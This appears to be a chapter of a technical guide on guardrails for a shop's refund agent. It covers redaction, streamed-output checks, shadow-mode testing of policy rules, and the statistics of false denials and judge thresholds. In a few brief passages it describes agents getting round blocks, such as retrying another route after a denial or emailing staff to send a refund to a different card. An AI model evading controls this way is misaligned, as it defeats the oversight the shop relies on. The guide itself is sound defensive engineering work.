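Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, used 200 more varied documents, most of them based on real ones. Their score is

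items correctly masked ÷ (items that must be masked + penalties for wrong masking),

with partial credit for partly masked items. If a reply contains two card numbers and the redactor masks one of them plus one harmless word, the score is 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.33. The best systems, large general models with tools, averaged 0.71. The best of the smaller specialised models reached 0.58.

People also disagree about what to mask, so the shop has to decide some cases itself, such as whether a reply may name the neighbour who took in a parcel. The 85 participants in the study agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the items that must be masked, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. This disagreement doesn't explain the low results, because the scoring mostly accepts either choice for context-dependent items.

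An output can reveal private information without containing a name or number that a redactor could find. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents reveal sensitive conclusions that follow only from combining several tool results. For example, a shop's agent might hint that a customer is pregnant after reading three of her orders.

### Masking tool results

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) measured how masking affects an agent's work by giving four models the same 200 tasks. Its software hides private file paths, passwords and similar values before the text reaches the company that runs the model.

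| What replaced the private values | Tasks completed, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5–100% |
| A generic label | 2.5% for all four |
| A placeholder that names the type of value | 20.5–38.5% |
| A substitute that keeps the value's structure | 89.5–100% |

Models use the form of a value, such as a file's extension, to plan their next call. If a key is replaced with a label such as `API_KEY`, the model may treat the key as missing or write a command that doesn't work. To avoid this, SlotGuard turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` and replaces a password with a fake one in the same format. It keeps the real values in a table and restores them just before a tool runs. Rewriting one turn takes about 14 microseconds. An optional model that looks for sensitive names adds about 742 milliseconds.

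The tasks were synthetic and depended heavily on the hidden values, so generic labels would probably do less harm in a shop. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) found a smaller effect on single replies. A judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt in 75–80% of comparisons. However, each test had only 20 or 50 samples, and a less preferred answer may still be adequate.

In the shop, `lookup_order` could return `[CARD_1, ending 4417]` in place of the card number. The model would put `[CARD_1]` into `issue_refund`, and the software would restore the number before R2's check. The software must not restore the number in `send_email`, because the customer would then receive it in full. If `issue_refund` looked up the card itself, the software wouldn't need to restore the number at all.

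Overmasking could also block every refund if R3 checked the masked order record, because a redactor that treats every date as personal data would remove the delivery date. The rules should therefore read the original result, while the model receives the masked copy.

### Streamed replies

Many applications show a reply while the model is still writing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that a check on the complete reply may come after the text has been sent. To check streamed text in time, the software has to buffer it, which means holding each piece back until the check has finished. Google's policy engine doesn't attempt such checks.

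In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the delay for a model that checks replies for harmful content. They replayed replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 ms.

| When the check runs | Added time | What the user can read before the check |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply has streamed | 36 ms | Everything |
| After each piece, while the model waits | 576 ms | Nothing |
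| After each piece, while the model writes the next | 36 ms | Nothing |

The last figure applies at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because at those speeds the model takes longer to write a piece than the software takes to check one. The user also has to wait for the first piece. At 20 tokens per second, ten tokens take half a second, while waiting for the whole reply would take eight seconds.

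*Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that if the check is slower than the model, either unchecked text reaches the user or the text is buffered and appears at the speed of the check. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks every token and takes about 22 ms for each, so it can check about 45 tokens per second. If the model writes 80 tokens per second, a buffered reply would appear at little more than half that speed. Check times also vary. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the median was 19 to 25 ms, but one check in ten took at least 57 to 61 ms.

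Checking partial text also causes false alarms, which can interrupt harmless conversations. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point.

R4 needs a different kind of buffer because a card number may arrive in several pieces, none of which looks like one. If the software withholds only the piece that completes the number, the customer may already have read the first 12 digits. The software should hold the text from the first digit until the run of digits ends, then mask it if necessary and release it. This delays the reply by only a few tokens.

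### Comparing fields before and after

To test a formatter, the shop can compare the facts in the session record, the agent's reply and the formatted reply. In this made-up test, a colleague has already refunded $200 for the espresso machine, and the remaining $420 is awaiting approval.

| Field | Session record | Agent's reply | Formatted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1187 | 1187 | 1187 |
| Already refunded | $200 | $200 | $620 |
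| Awaiting approval | $420 | $420 | Missing |
| Card | Ends in 4417 | Full number | Ends in 4417 |

The agent's reply matched the record, so the formatter caused the errors in the second and third rows. R4 requires only the change to the card number.

The test set needs plenty of failed, partial and pending refunds, because a formatter that always reports success would do well on ordinary traffic. Code should extract the fields where possible, since a model might repeat the formatter's mistake. If the formatter makes no errors in 300 tests, its error rate on similar replies is probably below 1%. To test a redactor, developers can plant known card numbers in different formats and count leaked numbers separately from harmless text that it masks.

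Masking a tool result can change what the agent does next, so the agent's next step should be tested. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses pairs of cases from τ²-bench's retail tasks that differ in a single tool result. The shop could likewise replay a conversation up to `lookup_order`, then continue it several times with the original result and several times with the masked one. If the agent proposes the right refund only with the original result, the masking has removed information the agent needs.

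## Testing a rule in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the decision point evaluates a rule on an agent's real tool calls and logs the verdict, but the enforcement point doesn't act on it. Administrators tested security rules this way on live systems long before agents existed. SELinux, a set of access controls for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs each action its policy forbids but lets the action proceed. Websites use a header called Content-Security-Policy to tell browsers where a page may load scripts and images from. If a site sends its rules in the report-only version of that header, browsers report what they would have blocked but still load it. A site can send both versions at once to enforce its current rules while it tests stricter ones.

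### The two switches in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches for shadow mode in AgentCore, the AWS platform that evaluates Cedar rules. One is set on the policy engine, which holds all the rules, and controls whether the gateway acts on the engine's decision. The other is set on each rule and controls whether that rule contributes to the decision.

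| | Rule set to `ACTIVE` | Rule set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to `ENFORCE` | The gateway enforces the rule | AgentCore logs the rule's verdict and enforces only the active rules |
| Engine set to `LOG_ONLY` | AgentCore logs the decision and enforces nothing | AgentCore logs the rule's verdict and enforces nothing |

The engine's switch takes precedence, so if the shop set the whole engine to `LOG_ONLY` to test R2, the gateway would also stop enforcing R3 and R5. That setting suits a new agent whose rules are all untested. To test one new rule on an agent that customers already use, the shop should leave the engine on `ENFORCE` and set only R2 to `LOG_ONLY`.

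These settings are easy to confuse. In AWS's sample list of rules, a log-only rule has the status `ACTIVE`, and only a separate field, `enforcementMode`, shows that AgentCore isn't enforcing it. If a developer omits that field when creating a rule, AgentCore enforces the rule from the start. For the engine, AWS's guide gives `ENFORCE` as the default mode, while *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists the mode as a required setting. It's safer for the shop to set both the rule's mode and the engine's mode explicitly every time.

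Google Cloud's dry run for its LLM judge is less fine-grained. An operator turns it on for the connection between the gateway and the judge, and every tool call is then allowed regardless of the verdict. The access rules on the same gateway have their own dry run, which Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* calls audit-only. A gateway can therefore enforce one kind of control while only logging another. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* points operators to a combined report of what four kinds of control would have blocked.

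### Matches and decision flips

Suppose R3 is active and R2 is in shadow mode. A customer asks for a refund to a new card, and the agent proposes it without looking up the order. R3 denies the call. R2 also matches, because the cards differ, but enforcing it would have changed nothing. The agent then looks up the order and proposes the same refund. R3 now allows it and R2 matches again, but this time enforcing R2 would have stopped the payment.

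AWS counts both calls as matches but only the second as a decision flip, a request whose outcome would have changed if the shadow rule had been enforced. AgentCore reports the two counts for each rule as `LogOnlyMatches` and `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`. AWS calls flips the key signal for promotion and says that a sustained count of zero means the rule won't block current traffic, but a zero can have several causes.

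| Matches | Flips | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No call broke the rule, or a mistake in the rule prevents it from ever matching |
| Many | None | The active rules already deny these calls |
| Many | Many | Enforcing the rule would change these outcomes |

AgentCore compares each shadow rule with the active rules but not with other shadow rules. If two shadow rules forbid the same 20 calls, each shows 20 flips, although promoting both would block only 20 calls in total. Once the shop promotes one of them, the other's flips on such calls drop to zero. The shop therefore needs to recount flips after every promotion.

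A flip can also change a denial to a permission. Cedar denies any call that no `permit` covers, so a new `permit` in shadow mode flips the calls it would newly allow. Testing a stricter `permit` in shadow mode doesn't show which calls it would block, because the existing `permit` still allows them. To test R2 this way, the shop has to write it as a `forbid`.

When an evaluation is incomplete, the log may lack matches or flips for that request, but the enforced decision is unaffected. AgentCore counts these cases as `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`. If R2 shows no flips in 1,000 calls but 40 evaluations were incomplete, the shop has reliable evidence about only 960 calls. Rule changes also take a few seconds to reach the engine, so the shop should leave out calls made around the time of an edit.

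AWS guarantees that a shadow rule never changes a decision, but a slow rule may still delay every call because the gateway evaluates shadow rules before it returns the response.

### What the log needs to contain

The number of flips shows how often R2 would have changed an outcome, but a person has to review the calls to find out whether those changes would have been right. Google Cloud's sample log entry for a refund has no arguments, session ID or enforcement mode, so a reviewer would have to look for them elsewhere. For R2, each record could contain these fields:

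| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID, session ID and time | Call 7 of session 5520, 14:02 | Removes duplicates and restores the order of events |
| Rule and version | R2, version 1 | Separates results from before and after an edit |
| Modes | Rule log-only, engine enforcing | Shows what the software could have blocked |
| Model and prompt version | Support agent, version 12 | Shows which agent the results apply to |
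| Tool and arguments | `issue_refund`, order 1187, $620, card token A | Shows what the agent proposed |
| Facts from other systems | Paying card, token B | Lets a reviewer or program repeat the check |
| Shadow verdict and reason | Deny, cards differ | Identifies a match |
| Enforced verdict | Allow | Identifies a flip |
| Evaluation status | Complete | Separates violations from technical faults |
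| Earlier flip in the session | No | Shows whether the session still resembles enforcement |
| Reviewer's label | Legitimate, replaced card | Allows the shop to calculate precision |

The evaluation status is useful because the Cedar version of R2 forbids a refund if `payingCard` is missing. A database outage would therefore fill the shadow log with flips. Enforcement would indeed block those refunds, but the flips aren't evidence that anyone used the wrong card.

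Logging software can lose records without warning. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal through which more than 12,000 developers use language models. Its first version sent usage records through an in-memory queue and lost records when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. The team moved the records to the access log of Envoy, the proxy the gateway runs on, because Envoy logs even interrupted and rejected requests. At one stage, Envoy silently dropped the fields that the team's own software had added, and only an end-to-end test revealed this.

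The shop can check its log by sending a test refund and reading every field of the resulting record. It can also compare the number of records with the number of refund calls the agent's application handled. If records are missing mainly from the busiest hours, the remaining flips may not be typical.

Traces, which follow a request through several services, are a poor substitute for a complete log because operators often keep only a sample of them. Google Cloud recommends tracing 1% or 0.1% of requests on a busy gateway. If 48 calls flipped, a 1% sample would have about a 38% chance of including any of them.

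Complete records put customers' privacy at risk. A shadow log for R2 links customers to their orders, their cards and perhaps their own words, and the shop collects all this for a rule that isn't protecting anyone yet. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime whose optional shadow checks record what would have happened and keep evidence without the content it concerns. This would protect the shop's customers better, but a reviewer couldn't judge whether the refund was legitimate without knowing whose card it was.

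As a compromise, the shop could keep full records only for flips and a random sample of other calls, restrict access to those records, and delete them after review. For the remaining calls, counts are enough. Sasidharan and colleagues similarly keep details of individual callers in a restricted store and mostly out of their general metrics.

R2 only has to check whether two cards are the same, so the log doesn't need their numbers. An ordinary hash, which turns each number into a fixed code, isn't safe. If the log also contains the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card, only six digits are unknown, and the checksum narrows those to 100,000 possibilities. A computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. The shop should instead log the payment provider's token for the card, or a hash that depends on a secret key stored elsewhere.

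### R2 on 1,000 refund calls

In this invented example, the shop runs R2 in shadow mode until the agent has proposed 1,000 refunds. R2 matches 60 of them. Another rule already denied 12 of those, so

60 − 12 = 48 calls flip.

Staff review the 48 and find that 36 were legitimate. In each of these cases, the bank had replaced the customer's card after the purchase, so the number had changed but the account hadn't. The other 12 refunds were going to somebody else's card or to an unrelated account. R2's precision, the share of its flips that were real violations, is

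12 ÷ 48 = 25%.

If the shop had enforced R2 from the start, it would have blocked three legitimate refunds for every violation. The developers had tested the rule with made-up orders, and none involved a replaced card.

They change R2 so that it also accepts a card if the payment provider lists it as a replacement for the one that was charged. Then they run the new version on the same 1,000 calls.

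| | First version | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 48 | 15 |
| Legitimate refunds among them | 36 | 3 |
| Violations among them | 12 | 12 |
| Precision | 25% | 80% |

The fix removes 33 of the 36 mistakes, and the rule still flags all 12 violations. The other three mistakes involve customers with replacement cards that their banks hadn't reported to the payment provider.

The shop can reuse old calls because R2 is a deterministic check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested such a check on 2,975 tool calls, first on completed runs and then in simulated live use, and got the same verdict both times on every call. Reusing old calls works only if the log contains every fact the rule uses. The first version of R2 didn't use data about replacement cards, so the developers now have to get it from the payment provider. The provider's records may now include replacements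 that it hadn't received when the agent proposed the refund. Some of the 33 mistakes might therefore have happened in live use even with the new rule.

The developers also wrote the fix after studying these calls, so 80% may be too optimistic for new traffic. They should keep the revised R2 in shadow mode and review the next flips too.

Google also recommends a dry run for its LLM judge, according to Help Net Security. But because a judge's verdicts vary, the shop would need to evaluate some calls several times to find out how much of a change in verdicts between two versions of the rule comes from the new wording.

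### A limit that blocks people on its first day

Some rules depend on what happened before the shop enabled them. The PayPal gateway lets administrators limit how much each person may spend on a group of models in a day, week or month. It keeps a running total for each person and model, and a limit adds up the relevant totals when a request arrives. The gateway blocks the request if

spending so far in this period ÷ limit ≥ 1.

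Suppose an administrator enables a $200 monthly limit on 20 October, when a developer has already spent $260 that month on the models it covers. The ratio of her spending to the limit is 1.3, so the gateway blocks her next request, although she has spent nothing since the limit took effect. She can still use other models, and the block ends on 1 November.

Sasidharan and colleagues designed the totals this way so that a new limit covers the whole current period without converting old data. Such a limit can block people immediately, so they first run new controls in shadow mode or a small pilot. Administrators can also test a draft limit against current totals to see who already exceeds it. The team does not report how many faulty limits these steps caught, so the support for them is the team's own experience.

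In shadow mode, the gateway keeps adding to the totals for such a limit, so someone who passes it on the 10th produces a flip with every later request for those models until the end of the month. Five hundred flips could all come from one person, so the number of people affected is more useful. The test should include the last days of the period, when most of those people will reach the limit.

Users of the gateway can also check how close they are to a limit while it is still in shadow mode. Some may spend less because of this, so the log may partly reflect their changed behavior. This probably makes the test more realistic, because users will have the same information after enforcement begins. If a spending check fails with an error, the gateway only logs the error in shadow mode, but it denies the request when it is enforcing the limit. Estimates of the effect of enforcement should therefore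 count those errors as denials.

The shop has the same problem with R1, which adds up all refunds on an order. If a customer received $450 last month, a further $100 refund on that order needs approval on R1's first day. If the software starts recording lookups only when R3 takes effect, R3 will block refunds in conversations that are already open, because they have no lookup on record. Running R3 in shadow mode first avoids this if the software records lookups during that time.

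### After the first would-be block

When a shadow rule flags a call, the software still lets it through, so the rest of the session differs from what would have happened under enforcement. For example, R2 flags a $180 refund to a new card, and the payment goes ahead. The customer then asks for $10 in postage, the agent sends it to the same card, and R2 flags that too. If R2 had been enforced, it would have blocked the first payment and the agent would have received a denial. The agent might then have used the original card for both payments, and R2 might not have flagged the second one.

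SELinux administrators face the same problem. If the policy forbids a program from entering a directory, permissive mode lets the program in and may then log a violation for every file it reads there. Enforcement would have stopped the program at the directory.

Enforcement can also cause violations that don't appear in the shadow-mode log. After a denial, an agent may try another route to the same result, as happened to one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues. The differences between shadow mode and enforcement can outlast the session. A refund that R2 would have blocked still counts towards R1's total for the order, so it may trigger an approval request a week later.

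The shop should therefore base its estimates on the first flip in each session. If the 48 flips in the example came from 40 sessions, eight of them are later flips and so less reliable, and the shop should also calculate R2's precision without them.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) report an experiment that supports using first flips. They gave six models simulated tools and asked for data that the models weren't allowed to retrieve. They ran the same scenarios without governance software, with software that only logged violations, and with software that blocked them. Silent logging changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, which could be chance. This was expected, because the models received the same text with and without logging.

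Blocking made little difference either (at most 4.5 points), and Cartagena and Teixeira report finding no deterrent effect. But their measure counts a run as unsafe if it contains even one forbidden attempt, and a model learns about the block only when the software denies a call, which is too late to deter the first attempt. The result suggests that shadow mode is a good guide to first attempts, but it isn't evidence about how agents behave after a denial.

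How much a rule harms ordinary work depends on how the agent responds to a denial. In Sapien's test on Toolathlon, the agent resolved most blocks within one retry, but in the LEANGUARD experiment, agents recovered fewer than one in ten denied actions. The shadow log can't show whether R2's 15 flips would mean 15 short delays or 15 customers without a refund.

To find out, the developers can restore each flagged session in a sandbox, a test environment with simulated tools. They return R2's denial in place of the refund and let the agent continue while another model plays the customer. They should try more than one model as the customer, because JevAct's telecom gain disappeared when a different model played that role.

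Approval rules have a similar gap. R1's shadow log shows how many requests would reach the staff and when, which helps the shop plan the staff's work. It can't show what the staff would have decided, or whether a customer would have given up while waiting.

Shadow results also apply only to the agent that produced them. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 3,887 tests with legitimate requests, and their rules flagged 3.8% of them. The share ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, though some flags were justified because DeepSeek sometimes retrieved far more data than the request needed. The overall share was 1.8% with an ordinary prompt, but 7.7% when the prompt encouraged the models to use tools. The shop should therefore repeat the shadow test if it changes its model or edits the system prompt, even if R2 hasn't changed.

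### Calls that the rule didn't match

In the example, R2 didn't match 940 of the 1,000 refund calls, and some of those may have been violations that it missed. Suppose a customer paid $400 for an order with one card and $220 with another, and the agent refunded all $620 to the second card. R2 would allow this because the second card was used to pay for the order, although the shop would want to return $400 to the first.

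The only way to find such cases is to review calls that no rule flagged. If staff check a random 200 of the 940 and find one violation, the best estimate for all 940 is

940 × 1 ÷ 200 ≈ 5.

R2 would then have caught 12 of about 17 violations that the other rules let through, or roughly 70%. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on one violation found in 200 calls. The 95% interval for the number R2 missed runs from 1 to about 26, so R2 may have caught anywhere from about a third to more than 90% of the violations.

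A larger sample would narrow the range, but staff would spend a lot of time finding a few violations. The shop can instead review a higher share of the refunds where it expects trouble, such as those for orders paid with two cards. It then has to estimate the violations in each group separately and add them up, or the risky refunds will count for too much in the total.

The sample should also include calls to other tools. R2 checks only `issue_refund`, so it can't match an email in which the agent asks the accounts department to send the money to a different card. Reviewing a few whole sessions would reveal this kind of workaround.

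### Paired runs for guidance

Shadow mode can't test how guidance, such as the Tool Guides of Shlomov and colleagues, affects the agent, because the model doesn't read the guidance and the log contains only what the agent did without it. It is still worth logging when a playbook's trigger would have fired. The shop could find out how often the trigger "refund" misses a customer who wants her money back.

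The effect of a new instruction is also hard to predict. Cartagena and Teixeira tested each of six models with an ordinary prompt, with added text urging caution, and with added text encouraging tool use. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden call for three of the models.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Urged caution | Encouraged tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
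| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The cautious text helped all six models, but by very different amounts. Encouragement to use tools made five of them less safe. DeepSeek appeared to become much safer, mainly because it made fewer tool calls, an average of 1.8 per run instead of 3.4. Among the runs in which it used any tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. A test of guidance should therefore also measure how many tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule.

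To test R3's reminder in the description of `issue_refund`, the shop can run the same tasks with and without it:

1. Collect 100 refund requests from past conversations and remove personal details.
2. Run each request in a sandbox with the old description and again with the new one. Keep the model, the other prompts and the simulated order records the same.
3. Record whether the agent proposes a refund before it looks up the order, and whether it completes the refund correctly.
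4. Compare the two results for each request.

In a made-up example, the agent skips the lookup in 30 requests with the old description and in 12 with the new one. It makes the same choice under both descriptions in 74 requests. In the other 26, the new description does better in 22 and worse in four. If the reminder had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests, so the reminder very probably works.

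Agents vary from run to run, so running each request several times gives a clearer result. But three runs of one request are less informative than one run each of three different requests. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario three times and treated the runs as independent, which made some differences look more certain than they were. When they kept only one run per scenario, 13 of their 16 significant comparisons remained significant. Such tests can be cheap, as their whole experiment of about 17,500 short runs cost roughly $120 in model fees.

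A sandbox can't reproduce everything that real customers do, so the shop may want a live comparison next. It would give the agent the new description in conversations with a random half of its customers and keep the old one for the rest. The shop has to assign descriptions by customer, not by call, because the description stays in the prompt for the whole conversation. R3's block stays on for both groups, so no refund can go out without a lookup during the test. The shop then compares the two groups on how often R3 denies a call and how many customers get the refund they are owed.

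## Deciding when to enforce a rule

The revised R2 flagged 15 of 1,000 refund calls, and three of those 15 were legitimate. The developers who wrote the rule may consider that good enough, while a manager who answers complaints about refused refunds may want another month of testing. The shop can use the figures to settle this only if it has decided beforehand what result it would accept.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) treats deciding when to enforce a rule as a problem of motivated reasoning, because the people who decide when a detector is ready often built it. The paper takes its remedy from experimental science, where researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data.

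### Promotion criteria for R2

The shop keeps the revised R2 in shadow mode for another 3,000 refund calls, which takes about eight days at 400 calls a day. Before the run starts, it writes down the criteria shown in the middle column. The results are invented for this example.

| Question | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many legitimate refunds would R2 block? | Less than 1%, at the 95% upper bound | 11, upper bound 0.6% |
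| How many flips are violations? | At least 50% | 34 of 45, or 76% |
| How many evaluations were incomplete? | Less than 0.5% | 6, or 0.2% |
| Does the log show the violation that the developers plant each day? | Every day | Every day |

R2 passes. AWS's signal for promotion, a sustained count of zero decision flips, would not help here because R2 is supposed to change some outcomes.

The minimum precision should depend on the harm from a violation (H) and the harm from a false denial (D). As in the comparison for R1, blocking the flagged calls is better than letting them through when the precision exceeds D ÷ (D + H).

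If a false denial costs $40 and the average refund is $200, the break-even precision is 17%. The shop requires 50% because $40 probably understates the effect on an honest customer whose refund it refuses.

The shop also has to decide who labels the flips and how to count inconclusive ones. Wu's protocol excludes inconclusive cases from the precision figure, which could hide false denials if many cases are inconclusive. The shop counts them as legitimate refunds instead.

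The length of the run has to stay fixed too. If the shop checked the results every day and stopped as soon as R2 passed, a bad rule would have several chances to pass by luck. If R2 fails, the developers revise it and test it on new calls. If the criteria prove faulty, Wu appends a correction and leaves the original text in place.

### How many calls are enough

Suppose a rule wrongly denies a share p of legitimate calls, and the calls are independent. The chance of seeing no false denials in n legitimate calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

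(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

With no false denials in 3,000 calls, the upper bound is therefore 0.1%. It rises with each false denial.

| False denials in 3,000 legitimate calls | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 11 | 0.37% | 0.61% |

Requiring zero false denials would reject many good rules. A rule with a true false-denial rate of 0.05% has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 calls without one. The shop should therefore set the limit well above the rate it expects, or use a longer run. R2's earlier run suggested a rate of about 0.3%, so a 1% limit gives it a fair chance of passing.

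Calls from the same session aren't independent. If a customer's bank has replaced her card, R2 will probably give the same wrong verdict on every refund in her session. If the 3,000 calls came from 300 sessions of ten calls each, then in the worst case each session counts as only one observation, and a clean run gives an upper bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. The simplest precaution is to count customers instead of calls.

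*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) takes a similar precaution with 60,000 artificial test cases generated in 30 batches. It bases its intervals on the 30 batch results because the cases aren't 60,000 independent observations of a real system. The run should also cover different conditions, such as a weekend and a sale, since 3,000 calls from one quiet afternoon would provide little evidence about either.

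### From calls to tasks

Even a low false denial rate per call can disrupt many tasks. If a task has k checked calls, each with an independent probability p of being wrongly denied, the chance of at least one false denial is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False denials per call | 5 checked calls | 20 checked calls | 100 checked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
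| 8.5% | 36% | 83% | Nearly all |

A customer's conversation with the shop has one or two refund calls, so a 1% limit is acceptable for R2. A rule that checks every call a coding agent makes needs a much lower limit. Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, so the share of disrupted tasks may be smaller than the figures in the table.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has a false-denial rate of 0.4%, and Anthropic reports 8.5% for its quick first pass alone. The slower second pass removes most of those false denials but raises the share of overreaching actions the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepts the remaining false denials because the agent usually has to retry only once after each. If each one ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

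The share of sessions with a denial doesn't measure whether the denials are correct. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Claude Code's business customers, include a denial, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would include a denial even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

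### When violations are rare

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 50 of which are violations. A check catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Legitimate calls | 500 | 99,450 | 99,950 |

Of the 545 calls the check flags, 45 are violations, so its precision is about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and legitimate calls, the same check would have a precision of 99%.

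Published results often come from balanced test sets. *Persona Guardrail* describes software from Uber that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended purpose. On its benchmark, where about half of the messages should be blocked, the best configuration had a precision of 96.3%. It caught 95.3% of the bad messages and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the good ones. If only one real message in 100 were bad, the same error rates would give a precision of about 21%.

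Reducing false flags would improve the precision of the check in the example much more than catching more violations would. Catching all 50 violations would raise precision only to 9%, while reducing the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 47%.

A rule with 8% precision can still justify a block if violations are expensive enough. If a false denial costs $40 and a violation costs $620, blocking breaks even at 6% precision. If the flagged calls went to staff for approval instead, more than nine in ten requests would be legitimate, and staff might soon approve them without reading them.

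### Choosing a judge's threshold

Some judges return a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the software denies a call. AWS recommends starting in shadow mode with a plausible threshold such as 0.7, collecting scores for days or weeks, and comparing them with labelled examples. Without a labelled set, the operator can sample prompts with high, medium and low scores and label them.

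AWS's guide is inconsistent about whether the log contains a score for every request or only for matched rules. If only matches produce scores, a test at a threshold of 0.7 can't show what a threshold of 0.6 would catch. The shop should therefore start testing with a threshold near zero.

Suppose the shop uses a judge for the rule "never promise compensation in an email". The shop logs 10,000 emails, and staff label a random sample from each range of the judge's scores.

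| Score | Emails | Labelled | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 350 | 70 | 4 | 20 |
| 0–0.4 | 9,500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates scale each sample up to its whole range. The shop can then compare thresholds, assuming an improper promise costs $50 and a false denial costs $10.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Legitimate emails blocked | Precision | Total cost of errors |
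|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | None | $4,500 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 80% | $2,600 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 80 | 47% | $1,800 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 410 | 18% | $4,100 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.6. Blocking emails in a score range saves money only if more than 10 ÷ 60, or 17%, of them are violations (the break-even precision). The share is about 30% between 0.6 and 0.8, but only 6% between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent could fix a blocked email by itself for $1, a threshold of 0.4 would be better.

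This estimate is least certain in the lowest range. None of the 200 labelled emails there were violations, but the true share could still be 1.5%, or about 140 violations among 9,500 emails. So the 0.6 threshold, which appears to catch 70 of 90 violations, might be catching only 70 of about 230.

The shop shouldn't read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of a violation. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues trained a model to score evidence such as change tickets, and it separated good evidence from bad very well. But its scores differed from the actual shares of good evidence by an average of about 23 percentage points, so they use the score only with a chosen threshold. The shop should also choose its threshold on one set of emails and check it on another.

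### Mechanizing the User's Eye

Wu's study applies preset criteria to a different kind of check. Once a day, an observer reads text that an agent system has already delivered. It looks for internal errors that a model has turned into believable prose, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. The observer can't stop a tool call. In shadow mode, its verdicts appear in a separate part of a report. In enforcing mode, they lower quality scores and alert a person. A false positive therefore does much less harm than a false denial under R2.

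The observer searches for five fixed patterns taken from past incidents. If one matches, a model judges the text and quotes its evidence, and the software discards any quote that isn't word for word. In offline tests, the patterns caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. They raised no false alarms on four good texts, but with so few texts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

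Wu set three criteria before reading the shadow data:

- No systematic false positive remains unfixed.
- The observer has found at least one real failure, or the shadow period had no verdicts.
- Days without a verdict cost almost nothing in model calls.

In the first run on live data, a pattern that looks for repeated filler text produced a false positive by matching star ratings that about ten sources repeat legitimately. In enforcing mode, this would have recurred every day. Wu fixed it the same day, and the observer then ran for 26 days in its official shadow period without issuing a verdict. It met all three criteria, and Wu switched it to enforcing mode.

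A clean shadow period is a weak criterion for enforcing a rule, because a detector that never works would also meet it. Wu argues that a quiet detector adds no noise and is easy to switch back, and that waiting indefinitely for a real failure would also be a bias. That argument is reasonable for an alert, but before a rule can block actions, the shop should also require proof that it catches a planted violation.

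The enforcing period was meant to last 14 days. Wu excluded one day because the field that recorded the mode was added partway through it, and lost another because the computer was off. The observer produced no verdicts on the other 12 days, so its precision was 0 ÷ 0. Wu reported this as undefined rather than as 100%, even though there were no false positives.

Twelve days without a false alarm are also limited evidence that false alarms are rare. If days are independent, false alarms could still occur on up to 22% of them. Including the 26 shadow days lowers this bound to about 8%. Neither figure measures how well the observer catches real failures. On 18 August, after the study had ended, a person noticed two faulty source labels that all five patterns had missed, and Wu added a sixth pattern.

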